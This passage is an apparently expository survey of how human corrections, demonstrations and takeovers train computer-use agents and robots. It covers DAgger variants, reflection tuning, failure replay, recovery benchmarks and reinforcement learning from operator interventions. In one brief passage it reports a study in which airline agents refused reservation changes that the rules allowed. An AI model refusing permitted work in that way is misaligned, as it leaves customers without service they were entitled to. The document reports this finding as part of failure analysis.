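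3. Record the action the expert chose, 5 degrees, and not the one the car carried out.
4. Let the expert continue from the slightly wrong position, so that the next recorded action is a correction.
5. Train by ordinary cloning on both kinds of demonstration together.

They prove that the clone's deviation from the expert's path then grows at most in proportion to *T*, instead of exponentially. The agent never has to act during data collection. The proof assumes that the expert can recover from small disturbances and that small changes in an action have small, smooth effects. The undisturbed runs are necessary because disturbances shift the average path, and a clone trained only on disturbed runs learns the shifted path.

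DART, a method from 2017, also adds noise while the expert acts. According to Zhang and colleagues, it shapes the noise to match the learned policy's errors, which requires several rounds with the expert. Their simpler version needs one round. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, it performed about as well as DART and DAgger. On a simulated humanoid it was more reliable than either, partly because DAgger collected labels on poor runs by early policies. The method failed badly when the disturbed actions were recorded instead of the intended ones. The experts in these tests were trained networks, so the disturbances could not bother them as they might a person. Zhang and colleagues also warn that uniform noise may be unsuitable for robots that do delicate work.

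The idea is harder to apply to an agent that writes messages and calls tools. The smoothness assumption fails because a cancellation can't be slightly wrong in the way that a steering command can be off by two degrees. In a simulator, developers could still replace an expert's action with a plausible mistake, such as cancelling the wrong booking, and record how the supervisor deals with it. They would have to guess which mistakes the agent is likely to make.

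Experts can also start demonstrations in awkward places. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that operates phone apps by tapping and typing. A user may make a request while halfway through an app, on an error page, or on a similar-looking page of the wrong app. For common requests, expert annotators therefore recorded the task from different starting pages. An expert who starts on the wrong page has to find the way back first, so the recording shows a recovery even though nobody made a mistake. The team collected much of its data on hundreds of real phones, because many commercial apps will not run in simulators and because expired logins, captchas and payment checks are hard to reproduce there.

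ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes recording novices as well as experts. The team installed a recording tool on annotators' own computers and asked them to think aloud as they worked. In a pilot, the team had tried to add the reasoning afterwards, but found it nearly impossible to reconstruct what annotators had been thinking. Experts demonstrated complex tasks, while novices worked out unfamiliar ones by exploring, making mistakes and searching the web. The novices' recordings often show how to find a setting when the user doesn't know where it is, which fluent experts rarely demonstrate.

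The drawback is that a novice's recording also contains wrong clicks, and plain cloning copies those along with the recoveries. ByteDance used these recordings in an early training stage meant to give the model broad knowledge, and reserved its best data for later fine-tuning. ByteDance gives no separate result for the novice recordings, so their contribution is unknown. The contribution of Xiaomi's starting pages is also unknown. Xiaomi's agent completed 72.0% of tasks on the company's own real-phone benchmark, but its training also included reinforcement learning and corrections of failed runs.

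Developers need to know what data is missing before they record demonstrations. *UI-Mate* (2026), from Tencent, observes that automated data collection favours tasks that are easy to set up. Short tasks in a single application become common, while long tasks, tasks that move information between applications, and recoveries from errors remain rare. The team sorted tasks into a tree of applications, capabilities and individual operations, and compared the amount of data on each branch with a target. If a branch had too little data, they generated more tasks for it. If it had plenty but agents still failed often, they suspected a broken task or environment. They then used human recordings of real work to add unusual cases that automated runs seldom reach.

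Even this approach draws on the agent's failures, since the team broke failed and stalled runs into smaller tasks and collected more data on those tasks. So a developer can use failures to decide what experts should demonstrate without asking them to label the failed runs.

### A fair test of the two approaches

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to give both approaches the same expert hours, model and tests. Suppose an airline assigns its supervisors at random to two teams with 200 hours each. One team records demonstrations, including rare fares and conversations that start just after a mistake. The other labels states that the agent reaches in a simulator. The hours must include time spent reading a long transcript before labelling its last message, and any time spent waiting for the agent to retrain. Both agents receive the same amount of training and then face the same new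 customers, some of them on an unfamiliar booking system. The researchers should also compare results after 20, 50 and 100 hours, because the better method may change as the data grow.

Li and Zhang come closest to comparing the methods at equal cost. They tested behavior cloning, their DAgger variant STAGGER, and a combination of the two on four simulated robot tasks. Each method had the same total budget, equal to 400 demonstrated steps on two of the tasks and 1,200 on the others. The combination spent between an eighth and a half of the budget on demonstrations and the rest on labels. When a label cost the same as a demonstrated step, the combination was about as good as STAGGER. When a label cost twice as much, a combination with a suitable share of demonstrations did best overall.

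They also construct a task that shows why combining demonstrations with expert labels can work better than using either alone. The expert walks along a cliff edge and sometimes steps down onto a safe slope, from which a wrong move leads to a rest area that the expert never enters. An agent trained only on demonstrations doesn't learn how to leave the rest area if it ends up there. An agent that starts with no demonstrations keeps falling off the cliff and takes a long time to learn to walk along the edge. Demonstrations teach the agent to walk along the edge, and a few labels are then enough to teach it to leave the rest area.

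These experiments are an incomplete comparison of corrections and demonstrations. The experts were neural networks that answer instantly, and Li and Zhang chose the two cost ratios themselves. Their demonstrations also lacked the noise and unusual starting points that advocates of better demonstrations recommend. Zhang and colleagues do compare improved demonstrations with DAgger, but their experts are also networks, and they leave the added benefit of repeated interaction to future work. Viano and colleagues give both methods the same number of runs, but that means equal hours only if labelling a run takes as long as demonstrating one.

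People supplied data for the computer-use agents, but those projects changed many things at once. *UI-Mate* includes one tightly controlled comparison, in which the agent attempted 33 office tasks with and without a demonstration to consult while it worked. Strict success rose from 17.2% to 35.4% with the demonstration. But the demonstrations came from a stronger agent's successful runs on the same tasks, and no group received corrections instead.

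The missing figure is the ratio of the time a person takes to give a label to the time they take to demonstrate a step. Li and Zhang's guarantee favours labels only when this ratio is well below *R*/*u*, or about 17 in the earlier example. If a supervisor needs ten minutes to read a conversation and label one message, but only 30 seconds to demonstrate each step, the ratio is 20 and the guarantee favours demonstrations. If she can label ten messages after reading the conversation once, the ratio falls to about 2.

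## How people repair the trajectories of computer-use agents

How long a correction takes depends on what the annotator has to do. Some of the most detailed accounts of this work come from companies that build computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software by looking at the screen and clicking, scrolling and typing. ByteDance first had annotators correct finished runs and later had them supervise runs as they happened. Xiaomi had annotators replay its phone agent's failures.

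### Correcting a finished run

Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *UI-TARS* that an agent trained only on error-free demonstrations may keep clicking a button that does not respond. They therefore let their agent attempt tasks on hundreds of virtual PCs. They used simple rules to discard runs with obvious faults, and a vision-language model, which reads both images and text, to score the rest. People then reviewed some of the surviving runs and, when they found an error, kept only the valid steps before it.

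That filter saves good steps but teaches the agent nothing about the error. For this the team added a procedure called *reflection tuning*:

1. An annotator finds the step *k* at which the agent's action was wrong or unhelpful.
2. The annotator writes the thought and action the agent should have produced at that step. (The agent writes a short thought before each action.)
3. The annotator then supposes that the mistake has already happened and writes the thought and action for step *k* + 1. The thought must acknowledge the mistake, and the action must begin to make up for it.

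Let *H* be the instruction and all the steps before *k*. At each step the agent sees a screenshot *o*, writes a thought *t* and takes an action *a*, and a prime marks what the annotator wrote. The first correction gives an *error-correction* pair:

*T*₋ = (*H*, *o*ₖ, *t*ₖ, *a*ₖ)

*T*₊ = (*H*, *o*ₖ, *t*′ₖ, *a*′ₖ)

The second gives a *post-reflection* pair:

*T*₋ = (*H*, *o*ₖ, *t*ₖ, *a*ₖ, *o*ₖ₊₁, *t*ₖ₊₁, *a*ₖ₊₁)

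*T*₊ = (*H*, *o*ₖ, *t*ₖ, *a*ₖ, *o*ₖ₊₁, *t*′ₖ₊₁, *a*′ₖ₊₁)

The two trajectories in each pair are identical up to the last thought and action, so they show a bad and a good response to the same situation. In the team's example, the agent means to bookmark a web page but clicks the button that closes it. The error-correction pair trains the agent to click the bookmark button. The post-reflection pair trains it to reopen the page so it can try again.

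A post-reflection pair covers only one step of the recovery. That is enough to reopen a page, but many mistakes take more steps to fix, and the agent has to learn the rest from other data.

### Supervising a live run

By September 2025, ByteDance had changed its method. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* argues that correcting finished runs is inefficient because annotators discover a weakness only after the task has failed, when they can no longer step in.

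1. An annotator receives a task and a virtual machine, with live video of its screen.
2. At each step, the latest version of the agent proposes several actions along with its reasoning.
3. The annotator accepts one of them or writes a better thought and action.
4. The chosen action takes effect, and the annotator sees the result before the next proposal.
5. From time to time, the company swaps in a newer version of the agent and new tasks, so that the work stays aimed at current weaknesses.

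Reading a long transcript before giving a label was the main cost in the earlier airline calculation. An annotator who has followed the run from the start doesn't have to do this, but she does have to watch all the steps that the agent gets right.

This supervision is only partly on-policy, although ByteDance describes it as strictly so. When the annotator overrides a proposed action, the mistake never takes effect, and the states that follow result from her choice. In DAgger, by contrast, the expert's label doesn't change the run, so the expert also labels the states that the mistake leads to. A live annotator can record a recovery only after she misses a bad action, so the live method is better for collecting corrections that prevent mistakes than corrections that repair them. Its advantage is that she sees immediately whether her correction worked, and the recording goes on to show how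 to finish the task.

### Replaying failures

Xiaomi's annotators work on failures that have already happened. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* lists three sources: logs from real use, with names, phone numbers and order numbers removed; automated tests that the company reruns on new versions; and trials in limited releases. An annotator replays the failed run, finds the first wrong step (Xiaomi's term is "first key error"), and supplies the corrected action and a short reason. The resulting record contains:

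- the task, the history of actions, and the screenshot at the wrong step
- the step's number, the agent's original action, and the type of error
- the corrected action, the annotator's reason, and the result of a quality check

The annotator corrects only the first error in a run, since most later errors follow from it. This also saves a great deal of work. For *ComputerSD* (2026), Kimi K3 judged every step of 1,776 runs by a smaller model and marked 20,471 steps as incorrect, more than 11 per run. The saving depends on annotators agreeing on which error came first, which is not always easy.

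The human correction shows what the agent should have done. To show how to recover from a mistake, Xiaomi uses a stronger model as a teacher. The teacher scores each of the agent's actions and explains the score. If several scores in a row fall below a threshold, the teacher takes over for a limited number of steps, brings the run back to a workable path, and returns control to the agent. Because the takeover is short, most of the states in the run are still ones the agent reached. The log records which model carried out each step.

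Waiting for several low scores before the teacher takes over makes sense when an agent is lost in a menu, since one wrong tap may do no harm. It would work less well for the airline agent, which can cancel a booking with a single tool call and may already have promised a refund by then.

### Choosing what to annotate

Someone has to notice a failure before anyone can annotate it. The airline customer asked for a cancellation and got one, so she may not complain, and the log shows a successful tool call. The mistake becomes visible only when someone compares the cancellation with the fare rules. An airline that looked for failures only among complaints and abandoned conversations would probably miss it.

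Other situations are hard for an agent even though it has done nothing wrong, such as when a login expires or an app asks for a fingerprint before a payment. Xiaomi collected about 5,000 samples of such abnormal states separately from its failed runs. It had observed more than fifty causes in real use and grouped them into 14 types, each with its own expected behaviour. At a captcha or a payment check, the agent should stop and hand control to the user. After a search with no results, it should skip that part of the task or go back. If it has repeated an action without any effect, it should stop. The agent also learned from these samples to close advertisements and unimportant pop-ups by itself.

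Developers can also create unfamiliar states on purpose. In *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* (2026), the agent acts for a set number of steps, and a model-guided run then continues from the state it reached. Training uses only continuations that pass a check. This produces recovery data without waiting for a user to run into the problem, though the states the agent reaches in a test environment may not resemble its failures in real use.

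### When the agent already knows the rule

A correction may also address the wrong problem. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) studied 142 failed runs by three OpenAI models on five benchmarks, including the original airline tasks. It divided each task into subtasks and marked the first one that failed. When an agent had to change a reservation, judging whether the rules allowed the change was one subtask and making the change was another. The judgement was the weak point in the airline tasks. Broken or misapplied rules accounted for 21% of GPT 4.1's airline failures, 42% of GPT 4.1 mini's and 50% of o3's. In some of these failures, the agent refused a change that the rules allowed.

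The researchers then gave a model only the information it needed for the operation it had got wrong. An agent that had miscalculated an average, for instance, consistently got it right when given just the list of numbers. The models could also apply the airline's rules correctly when given the rules alone. Song and colleagues conclude that the cause was *context distraction*, which means that by the time the agent has to decide, the instructions, conversation and tool results have crowded its input with other material.

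What a correction should contain depends on whether the agent lacks a rule or fails to apply it. If an airline agent doesn't know that a basic economy ticket without insurance is normally non-refundable, the annotator has to teach it the rule. If it knows the rule but overlooks it in a long conversation, restating the rule adds little. The agent needs to learn when to apply it, so the useful label is the lookup just before the cancellation. The training example should then include the whole conversation, because cutting it to the relevant lines would remove the long context that caused the mistake. An annotator could tell which case applies by asking the model about the rule outside the conversation.

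The test slightly overstates the models' ability, however, because picking out the relevant facts is part of the agent's job, and whoever strips the input down to those facts has already done it.

Song and colleagues' own remedy was to change the software instead of the model, by having tools check the rules, sort results and do common calculations. Average success rates rose by 6.7% to 12.5%, depending on the benchmark, without any training. The airline results support the rule checks less well than the other changes. On 30 tasks, GPT 4.1's errors in handling tool results fell from five to two, but its rule violations stayed at three. These numbers are too small to settle much. An airline would still be wise to have the tool check actions as serious as cancellations, because the tool can block a wrong call whatever the agent has learned.

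### From a repair to training records

To train on a correction, developers leave the mistake in the history and use only the corrected response as the target. Let *y* be that response, divided into tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model writes one at a time. With task *x*, history *h* and current screen *o*, training minimises the same logarithmic loss as in cloning:

*L* = −Σⱼ log *p*(*y*ⱼ | *x*, *h*, *o*, *y*₁, …, *y*ⱼ₋₁)

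The sum covers only the corrected response, because including the agent's wrong action would teach the model to repeat the mistake. The wrong action stays in the history because the recovery would make no sense if developers deleted it, since the airline agent would be apologising for a cancellation that never happened.

Xiaomi treats loops the same way. When the agent repeats an action without effect, the repeated steps stay in the history but are no longer training targets. The step that breaks the loop remains a target, so the model learns what to do after several failed attempts. But Xiaomi's agent keeps only a fixed number of recent responses in its history, so it has to infer earlier mistakes from the screen or its own notes.

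The agent's original action can also be useful as an example of what to avoid. Qin and colleagues used *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. Let *s* be the state, *a*′ the corrected action, *a* the original one, and π₀ the model before this stage of training. For one pair, the loss is

*L* = −log σ( β log [π(*a*′ | *s*) / π₀(*a*′ | *s*)] − β log [π(*a* | *s*) / π₀(*a* | *s*)] )

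Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to π₀. The loss falls as the model makes the corrected action more likely than it was under π₀ and the original action less likely.

Suppose the airline agent, in the state just before the mistake, cancels the booking 60% of the time and looks it up 20% of the time. At first π equals π₀, so both fractions are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training lowers the probability of cancelling to 10% and raises that of the lookup to 60%, the loss with β = 0.1 falls to about 0.56. Training on the lookup alone would also make the lookup more likely, but that loss would not single out the cancellation as the action to avoid.

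The complete airline run has four steps. The agent asks for the customer's user ID and booking number, asks her to confirm the cancellation, calls the cancellation tool, and tells her that a refund is on its way. A supervisor marks the third step as the first wrong one, though she could argue for the second, since the agent asked for confirmation before it knew whether it could cancel. The supervisor then writes separate corrections for the third and fourth steps.

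| Record | What the model reads | Target | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | The rulebook, the request, the first two steps and the customer's replies | "I need to check the fare before I cancel", then the call that looks up the booking | The cancellation call |
| Recovery | All of the above, plus the cancellation call and the tool's confirmation | "I cancelled without checking the fare", then a message that admits the mistake and offers to bring in a colleague | The message promising a refund |

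Each row yields two training records. The first three columns make a supervised example, and adding the last column makes a preference pair. The first row ends with the lookup, so the agent must still learn from demonstrations to refuse once it sees the fare. The second row ends with the offer of help, so the transfer needs another label.

Under live supervision, the supervisor would have replaced the cancellation call with the lookup before the cancellation took effect. The agent would then have read the fare and perhaps proposed a refusal, which she could have accepted. This would have filled the gap in the first row but produced nothing for the second. With Xiaomi's method, the supervisor would write the first correction and her reason for it, and a teacher model would carry out the recovery, including the transfer.

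### Measuring recovery

Pass-or-fail scoring can give the same score to an agent that seldom makes mistakes and one that makes many but recovers. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GUI-RobustEval, a test that measures recovery separately by starting each agent in a run that has already gone wrong.

1. The researchers gathered about 1,500 failed runs by 12 agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks.
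2. Human experts found the action that caused each failure, sorted it into 11 types of error, and fixed any unrelated mistakes before it.
3. To set up a test, the system restores a snapshot of the computer and replays the correct steps, the mistake, and a chosen number of steps that followed it in the original run.
4. The agent takes over with all of these steps in its history and tries to finish the task.

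The benchmark has 1,216 such cases and two main scores. The *error-awareness rate* is the share of cases in which the agent recognises in its first thought that something has gone wrong. A model labels this, and its labels matched people's on at least 96% of a sample. The *post-error success rate* is the share of tasks the agent goes on to complete.

Recovery became harder the longer a mistake went uncorrected. OpenCUA-32B, an open model, finished 37.2% of tasks when it took control one step after the mistake and 25.9% when it took control five steps after. The researchers suggest this is because the computer's state drifts further from the goal and the wrong steps in the history mislead the agent. The type of mistake also mattered. Agents completed 43.1% of tasks on average after clicking the wrong button or menu item, but only 12.7% after working on the wrong file, column or slide.

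Noticing a mistake did not guarantee recovery. GPT 5.1 recognised the error in 33.9% of cases when it worked alone and in 34.6% when a second model, Jedi-7B, located the places to click. From one step after the mistake, it finished 16.5% of tasks alone and 44.2% with Jedi-7B. A low recovery score can come from poor clicking as much as from poor judgement, and training on more examples of acknowledging mistakes would not fix poor clicking.

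The test is also artificial because the agent inherits mistakes that other agents made, including some it might never make itself, and the system has to translate them into its own format. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) describes a measure that uses each agent's own failures. Ten graduate students in AI marked the step that caused a failure and the step where the agent first recognised it. The number of steps between them is the agent's *latency*. A run in which the agent never recognises the failure has no latency, so a short average could mean that the agent notices only obvious failures.

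### What the human corrections contribute

There is little direct evidence of how much the human corrections helped. Qin and colleagues tested their agents on OSWorld before and after the DPO stage, which used the annotators' pairs. With a limit of 15 steps, the smaller agent improved from 17.7% to 18.7% (about 4 more tasks) and the larger from 18.8% to 22.7% (about 14 more). But both agents had already trained on the corrected steps in the ordinary way, so the comparison measures only the benefit of adding DPO. The total contribution of the corrections is unknown.

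How much live supervision contributes is also unknown. UI-TARS-2 scored 47.5% on OSWorld, compared with 24.6% for the first UI-TARS, but ByteDance had also moved to a larger model and added extensive reinforcement learning. Xiaomi likewise reports scores only for its complete system. Its agent did worst on the 16 tasks labelled "Safety & Reflection", completing 43.8% of them. Those tasks mostly test whether the agent refuses purchases and recognises impossible requests, so they are a poor test of whether it learned to recover from its own mistakes.

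Bu and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of human recovery data. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on four datasets of 100,000 steps each. The first contained only ordinary steps from human demonstrations. The second replaced a tenth of those with recovery steps from the human recordings. The third instead took its recovery steps from runs in which models had generated recoveries from agents' errors. The fourth was generated entirely by models.

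| Ordinary steps (90–100%) | Recovery steps (10%) | Success after an error | Success on OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | None | 10.4% | 15.3% |
| Human | Human | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| Human | Model | 19.5% | 18.8% |
| Model | Model | 22.1% | 21.4% |

The human recovery steps helped only slightly, while the model-made ones nearly doubled the success rate after an error. The people in these recordings were recovering from their own slips while demonstrating a task and had never seen the agents' mistakes, whereas the models started from states where agents had gone wrong. Because the two sets differ in both who made the mistake and who repaired it, the comparison does not show that people are worse at correcting agents. Bu and colleagues attribute the difference to who made the mistake. If they are right, human corrections of an agent's own errors, like those at ByteDance and Xiaomi, could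 help much more than the human data in this test.

More recovery data did not always help. With the model-made data, performance on OSWorld was best when recovery steps made up 10% of the total. At 30%, success fell to 14.8%, lower than with no recovery steps. The researchers blame ineffective reflection. Even their best agents sometimes wasted steps reconsidering actions that needed no correction.

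## Human takeovers in robot learning, as actions to copy or as evidence

A supervisor of a computer-use agent can approve or replace each action before it takes effect. A robot arm may receive 30 or 50 commands a second, too many to review individually, so its supervisor takes the controls instead. Robotics researchers have studied these takeovers for years and have the most direct evidence on how useful human corrections are. Some train the robot to copy the operator's actions. Others treat the takeover as evidence, which a reinforcement-learning algorithm combines with the results of the robot's own attempts.

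### Who decides when to take over

DAgger asks people for labels while the agent may be in control. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that this can be unsafe, and that drivers feel a lag between the wheel and the car, which is likely to make their labels worse. In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), a person watches the robot and takes over when it gets into trouble, and the robot then trains on what the person did while in control. The method also learns a safety threshold for the model's uncertainty, which helps predict where the trained policy will perform well. HG-DAgger did better than DAgger and behaviour cloning in simulated and real driving.

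Human gating requires someone to watch the robot all the time. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) has the robot request help instead. According to *Physical AI*, the robot does so when a state is novel, meaning that several policies disagree about what to do, or risky, meaning that the estimated chance of completing the task is low. The two estimates complement each other because a familiar state can still be risky, such as when a robot holds a full cup at the edge of a table in a kitchen where it has often worked. But both estimates come from trained models, which may be wrong in the states where the robot most needs help.

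These methods are now mostly of historical interest, though HG-DAgger remains a common baseline. The newer systems described here leave the decision to a person and differ in how they use the takeover.

DAgger's guarantee does not extend to takeovers, because they provide no labels for the states before the person stepped in. If the person steps in late, the action that caused the trouble receives no correction.

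### The case for copying takeovers

Copying human takeovers is simple because it needs no reward and no *critic*, a model that estimates how well a run will go from a given state. Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Training in Deployment* that critics are hard to train on real robots because they get so little feedback. Each plan their robot makes contains 700 numbers (50 steps for 14 joint and gripper dimensions), while a whole run may yield only one label, success or failure.

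Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, kept the training method and changed what operators do during a takeover. Operators usually push the task forward from wherever the robot got stuck. Hu and colleagues gave them two rules:

1. Recover, then correct. The operator first moves the robot back to a familiar position, and then completes the current part of the task from there. A heat map on the operator's screen shows where the grippers spent their time in the original demonstrations.
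2. End the run after the takeover. Otherwise the robot would begin the later parts of the task in states that a person had helped to produce, which may differ from those it reaches alone.

Under the first rule, the operator has to undo progress, so the recorded actions are not the quickest way to finish, but Hu and colleagues argue that they are easier to learn. A hanger can be almost anywhere above a shirt before the robot inserts it, but it has to enter the collar precisely. Backing out therefore takes less skill than inserting, and a robot that can back out can try again. If each attempt independently succeeds half the time, three attempts give an 87.5% chance of success. The argument fails when a bad attempt does lasting damage, such as tearing the shirt.

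The team tested RaC on three real tasks with a two-armed robot: hanging a shirt, sealing an airtight container, and packing a burger into a takeaway box. A fourth task, assembling blocks, was in simulation. The team first trained the robot on ordinary demonstrations, then repeatedly collected takeovers and retrained it. After 5 hours of data, it completed 78.3% of 60 shirt-hanging trials. One earlier project had reached 75% with about 89 hours of demonstrations, and another had reached roughly 64% with 116 hours. But those projects used different robots, and Hu and colleagues had to estimate the 89 hours from the number of demonstrations and the 64% from a diagram.

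The comparison on RaC's own robot is more informative. RaC was at least twice as data-efficient as ordinary demonstrations at shirt hanging, and it consistently outperformed HG-DAgger. HG-DAgger did better than training on the same amount of demonstration data, which supports the case for corrections. But the data budget excluded runs that the robot completed by itself, though someone had to watch those too.

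Both rules seem to matter. In the simulated task, takeovers without the first rule contained 3 to 10 frames of pushing forward for every frame of recovery, compared with 1 or 2 under RaC. Ending the run after each takeover also improved results, even without the first rule. Hu and colleagues report that policies from later rounds made more recoveries and succeeded more often. This correlation is weaker evidence that recoveries cause success, because the later policies had also trained on more data of every kind.

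HG-DAgger and RaC discard most of what the robot itself did. Gu and colleagues' system, TIDE, uses much more of it:

1. The robot works on the task and a person takes over when necessary. The system records who produced each action.
2. It divides the record into 50-step chunks and labels each one "human" or "policy". It drops chunks that contain both.
3. It keeps only runs that the operator confirms as successful.
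4. The model trains on both kinds of chunk with the label as an extra input. Older demonstrations count as human.
5. When the robot acts, the label is always set to "human".

The label lets the model learn from the robot's own successful behaviour without treating it as the operator's. The label doesn't indicate whether an action was good. In one task, inserting a screwdriver bit into a holder, people controlled 3.7% of the recorded steps, or about 48 seconds out of 21.6 minutes. Training draws equally on human and policy chunks so that the policy data doesn't outweigh the human data.

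On that task, TIDE completed 80.0% of the subtasks in 20 trials, compared with 65.0% without the labels and 67.5% with only the human chunks. Each trial had two subtasks, so the differences are six and five subtasks out of 40. Across four tasks, TIDE made more progress than a policy trained on a matching amount of new demonstrations. TIDE also retrains the robot during the session, but this had little effect on the final result. A version that trained only after collecting all its data did equally well on one task and was one or two trials out of 20 behind on the others. The practical gain is speed, since each session took less than an hour, although training ran on eight H100 GPUs.

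TIDE's filter does not remove poor actions from successful runs. If an operator fumbles for several seconds before inserting the bit, the fumbling becomes an example of human behaviour, which the robot reproduces when it works alone.

### The case for treating takeovers as evidence

With reinforcement learning, a robot can learn from a human's fumbled takeover without learning to copy the mistakes. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced a system that does this, HIL-SERL, in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*.

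1. People record 20 to 30 demonstrations and train a classifier that recognises when the task is complete. The robot earns a reward only for completing it.
2. The robot practises, and an operator can take over with a SpaceMouse, a hand controller that moves in three dimensions.
3. Each training batch draws half its data from the demonstrations and half from practice.
4. A critic learns *Q*(*s*, *a*), the reward to expect after action *a* in state *s*.
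5. The policy learns to choose actions with a high *Q*.

The critic learns by matching each estimate to the reward just received plus a discounted estimate for the next step:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ≈ *r* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *s*′ is the next state, *a*′ is the action the current policy would take there, and γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a success worth 1 counts as 0.61 if it comes 50 steps later and 0.37 if it comes 100 steps later. A slow takeover that ends in success still shows that the robot can succeed from that state. If the robot later finds a quicker way, that way gets a higher *Q* and the policy moves towards it.

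HIL-SERL learned tasks such as assembling a computer motherboard and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower in 1 to 2.5 hours of training each, with nearly perfect success on almost all of them. On average, it succeeded about twice as often as imitation learning trained on the same number of human episodes, and it finished tasks 1.8 times as fast. HIL-SERL also learned from its own practice, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from treating takeovers differently.

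The company Physical Intelligence applied a related idea to a much larger model. A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a method called RECAP for improving such a model after it has learned from demonstrations. RECAP also begins with practice runs and optional takeovers, and people mark each run as a success or a failure. A critic then learns to predict *V*, which is minus the number of steps left until success, with a large penalty for failure. (The team rescales these values, which does not affect the idea.) The *advantage* of what the robot did over the next 50 steps is

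*A* = −50 + *V*(after) − *V*(before)

Suppose the critic predicts 400 remaining steps. If it predicts 320 after 50 more steps, the advantage is −50 − 320 + 400 = 30, so the robot made faster progress than expected. If it predicts 370, the advantage is −20. RECAP labels an action "Advantage: positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The model trains on all the data with these labels as part of its input, and the robot then acts with the label set to "positive". Bad actions remain useful because the model learns from them what a negative label means.

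However, RECAP labels every human correction positive, even if the critic gives it an advantage of −20, so it comes close to copying them. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always give good corrections, but warn that taking over disrupts the task, that even experts vary in quality, and that takeovers cannot improve fine points such as overall speed. They rely on people to fix large mistakes and on the robot's own practice to refine the rest.

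RECAP more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour for folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. Takeovers were not always necessary. Two rounds of 300 runs without human corrections increased successful folds per hour by 50% in a T-shirt and shorts task. In another test, also without corrections, the robot learned to stop folding a shirt with its collar face down and succeeded 97% of the time. Box assembly output doubled after two rounds, each with 600 autonomous runs and 360 runs with takeovers. Amin and colleagues did not train a version without takeovers, so how much they contributed to the gain is unknown.

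The assumption that corrections are good is especially doubtful for humanoid robots. In *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics, an operator wears a virtual-reality headset and controls a humanoid's body and hands through motion capture. The operator has to match the robot's pose before taking over, but the match is never perfect. Even skilled operators then hesitate, pull the hand back, or need time to adapt. ROVE divides each run with a takeover into the robot's own attempt, the operator's *adaptation stage*, and the recovery.

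The reward is −1 per step, with a penalty of 500 if the robot fails by itself. ROVE applies the same penalty at the end of the adaptation stage. Without it, a run that a person rescued would look like an ordinary success, and so would the mistakes that made the rescue necessary. The placement matters because a penalty at the start of the takeover would leave the operator's hesitation among the actions that led to success. In a test on wiping a whiteboard, moving the penalty to the start reduced success from 65% to 50%. (ROVE's standard version, whose critic looks fewer steps ahead, reached 80%.)

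ROVE also changes how the critic averages over good and bad outcomes. An ordinary critic predicts the mean. ROVE's training gives outcomes above its estimate a weight of 0.7 and those below it a weight of 0.3. Suppose that from some state, half the runs recover at a cost of 100 and half end at a cost of 500. The mean value is −300. The weighted estimate *v* satisfies

0.7(−100 − *v*) = 0.3(*v* + 500)

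which gives *v* = −220. The estimate leans towards the better recoveries in the data, so a clumsy recovery from the same state is more likely to get a negative advantage. To give the critic more examples, people also filmed themselves doing each task 180 times, half of them failures. The policy could not copy these videos, because they contain no robot actions, but the critic could learn from them what progress looks like.

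Over three rounds, success rose from 45.0% to 80.0% for wiping the whiteboard, a gain of 7 trials out of 20, and from 56.7% to 86.7% for putting bread in a toaster, a gain of 9 trials out of 30.

### BEE: following people where they are consistent

A takeover can also be good in some respects and poor in others. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied a robot that plugs in a phone charger. Across seven joints of the arm that people corrected, the spread of the corrections was about three times as large on the least consistent joint as on the most consistent one. BEE uses this spread to decide how closely the robot should follow the operator.

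1. A VLA, which BEE leaves unchanged, proposes an action *ã*. In practice this is a short sequence of movements with *D* numbers in all.
2. A *correction model* predicts how a person would change that proposal. For each dimension *i*, it gives an average change μᵢ and a variance σᵢ². It learns from records of what the VLA proposed and what the operator did instead.
3. The predicted human action is *h* = *ã* + μ.
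4. A small additional policy adjusts the proposal to produce the final action *a*. It learns to maximise

*Q*(*s*, *a*) − η‖*a* − *ã*‖²

subject to

ρ = (1/*D*) Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ)² / σᵢ² ≤ ε

The first expression rewards actions that a critic predicts will succeed and penalises large departures from the VLA's proposal. The limit on ρ keeps the action close to the predicted human one. Dividing by the variance makes a departure count more where people act more consistently. For the charger task, η was 1 and ε was 0.3.

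Consider a simplified version with two dimensions, a sideways shift and a turn of the wrist. The VLA proposes no change, so *ã* = (0, 0). People in this situation shift the charger by 0.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. They also turn the wrist by 0.4 on average, but with a standard deviation of 0.6. The predicted human action is therefore (0.4, 0.4), and the limit is

½[(*a*₁ − 0.4)² / 0.04 + (*a*₂ − 0.4)² / 0.36] ≤ 0.3

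The shift can differ from the human average by at most 0.15 if the wrist matches its own average, and the wrist can differ by at most 0.46 if the shift matches. The table compares three possible actions, with invented values for *Q*.

| Action | (*a*₁, *a*₂) | *Q* | *Q* minus the penalty | ρ | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the average person | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0 | Yes |
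| Shift without turning | (0.4, 0) | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.22 | Yes |
| Turn without shifting | (0, 0.4) | 0.85 | 0.69 | 2.0 | No |

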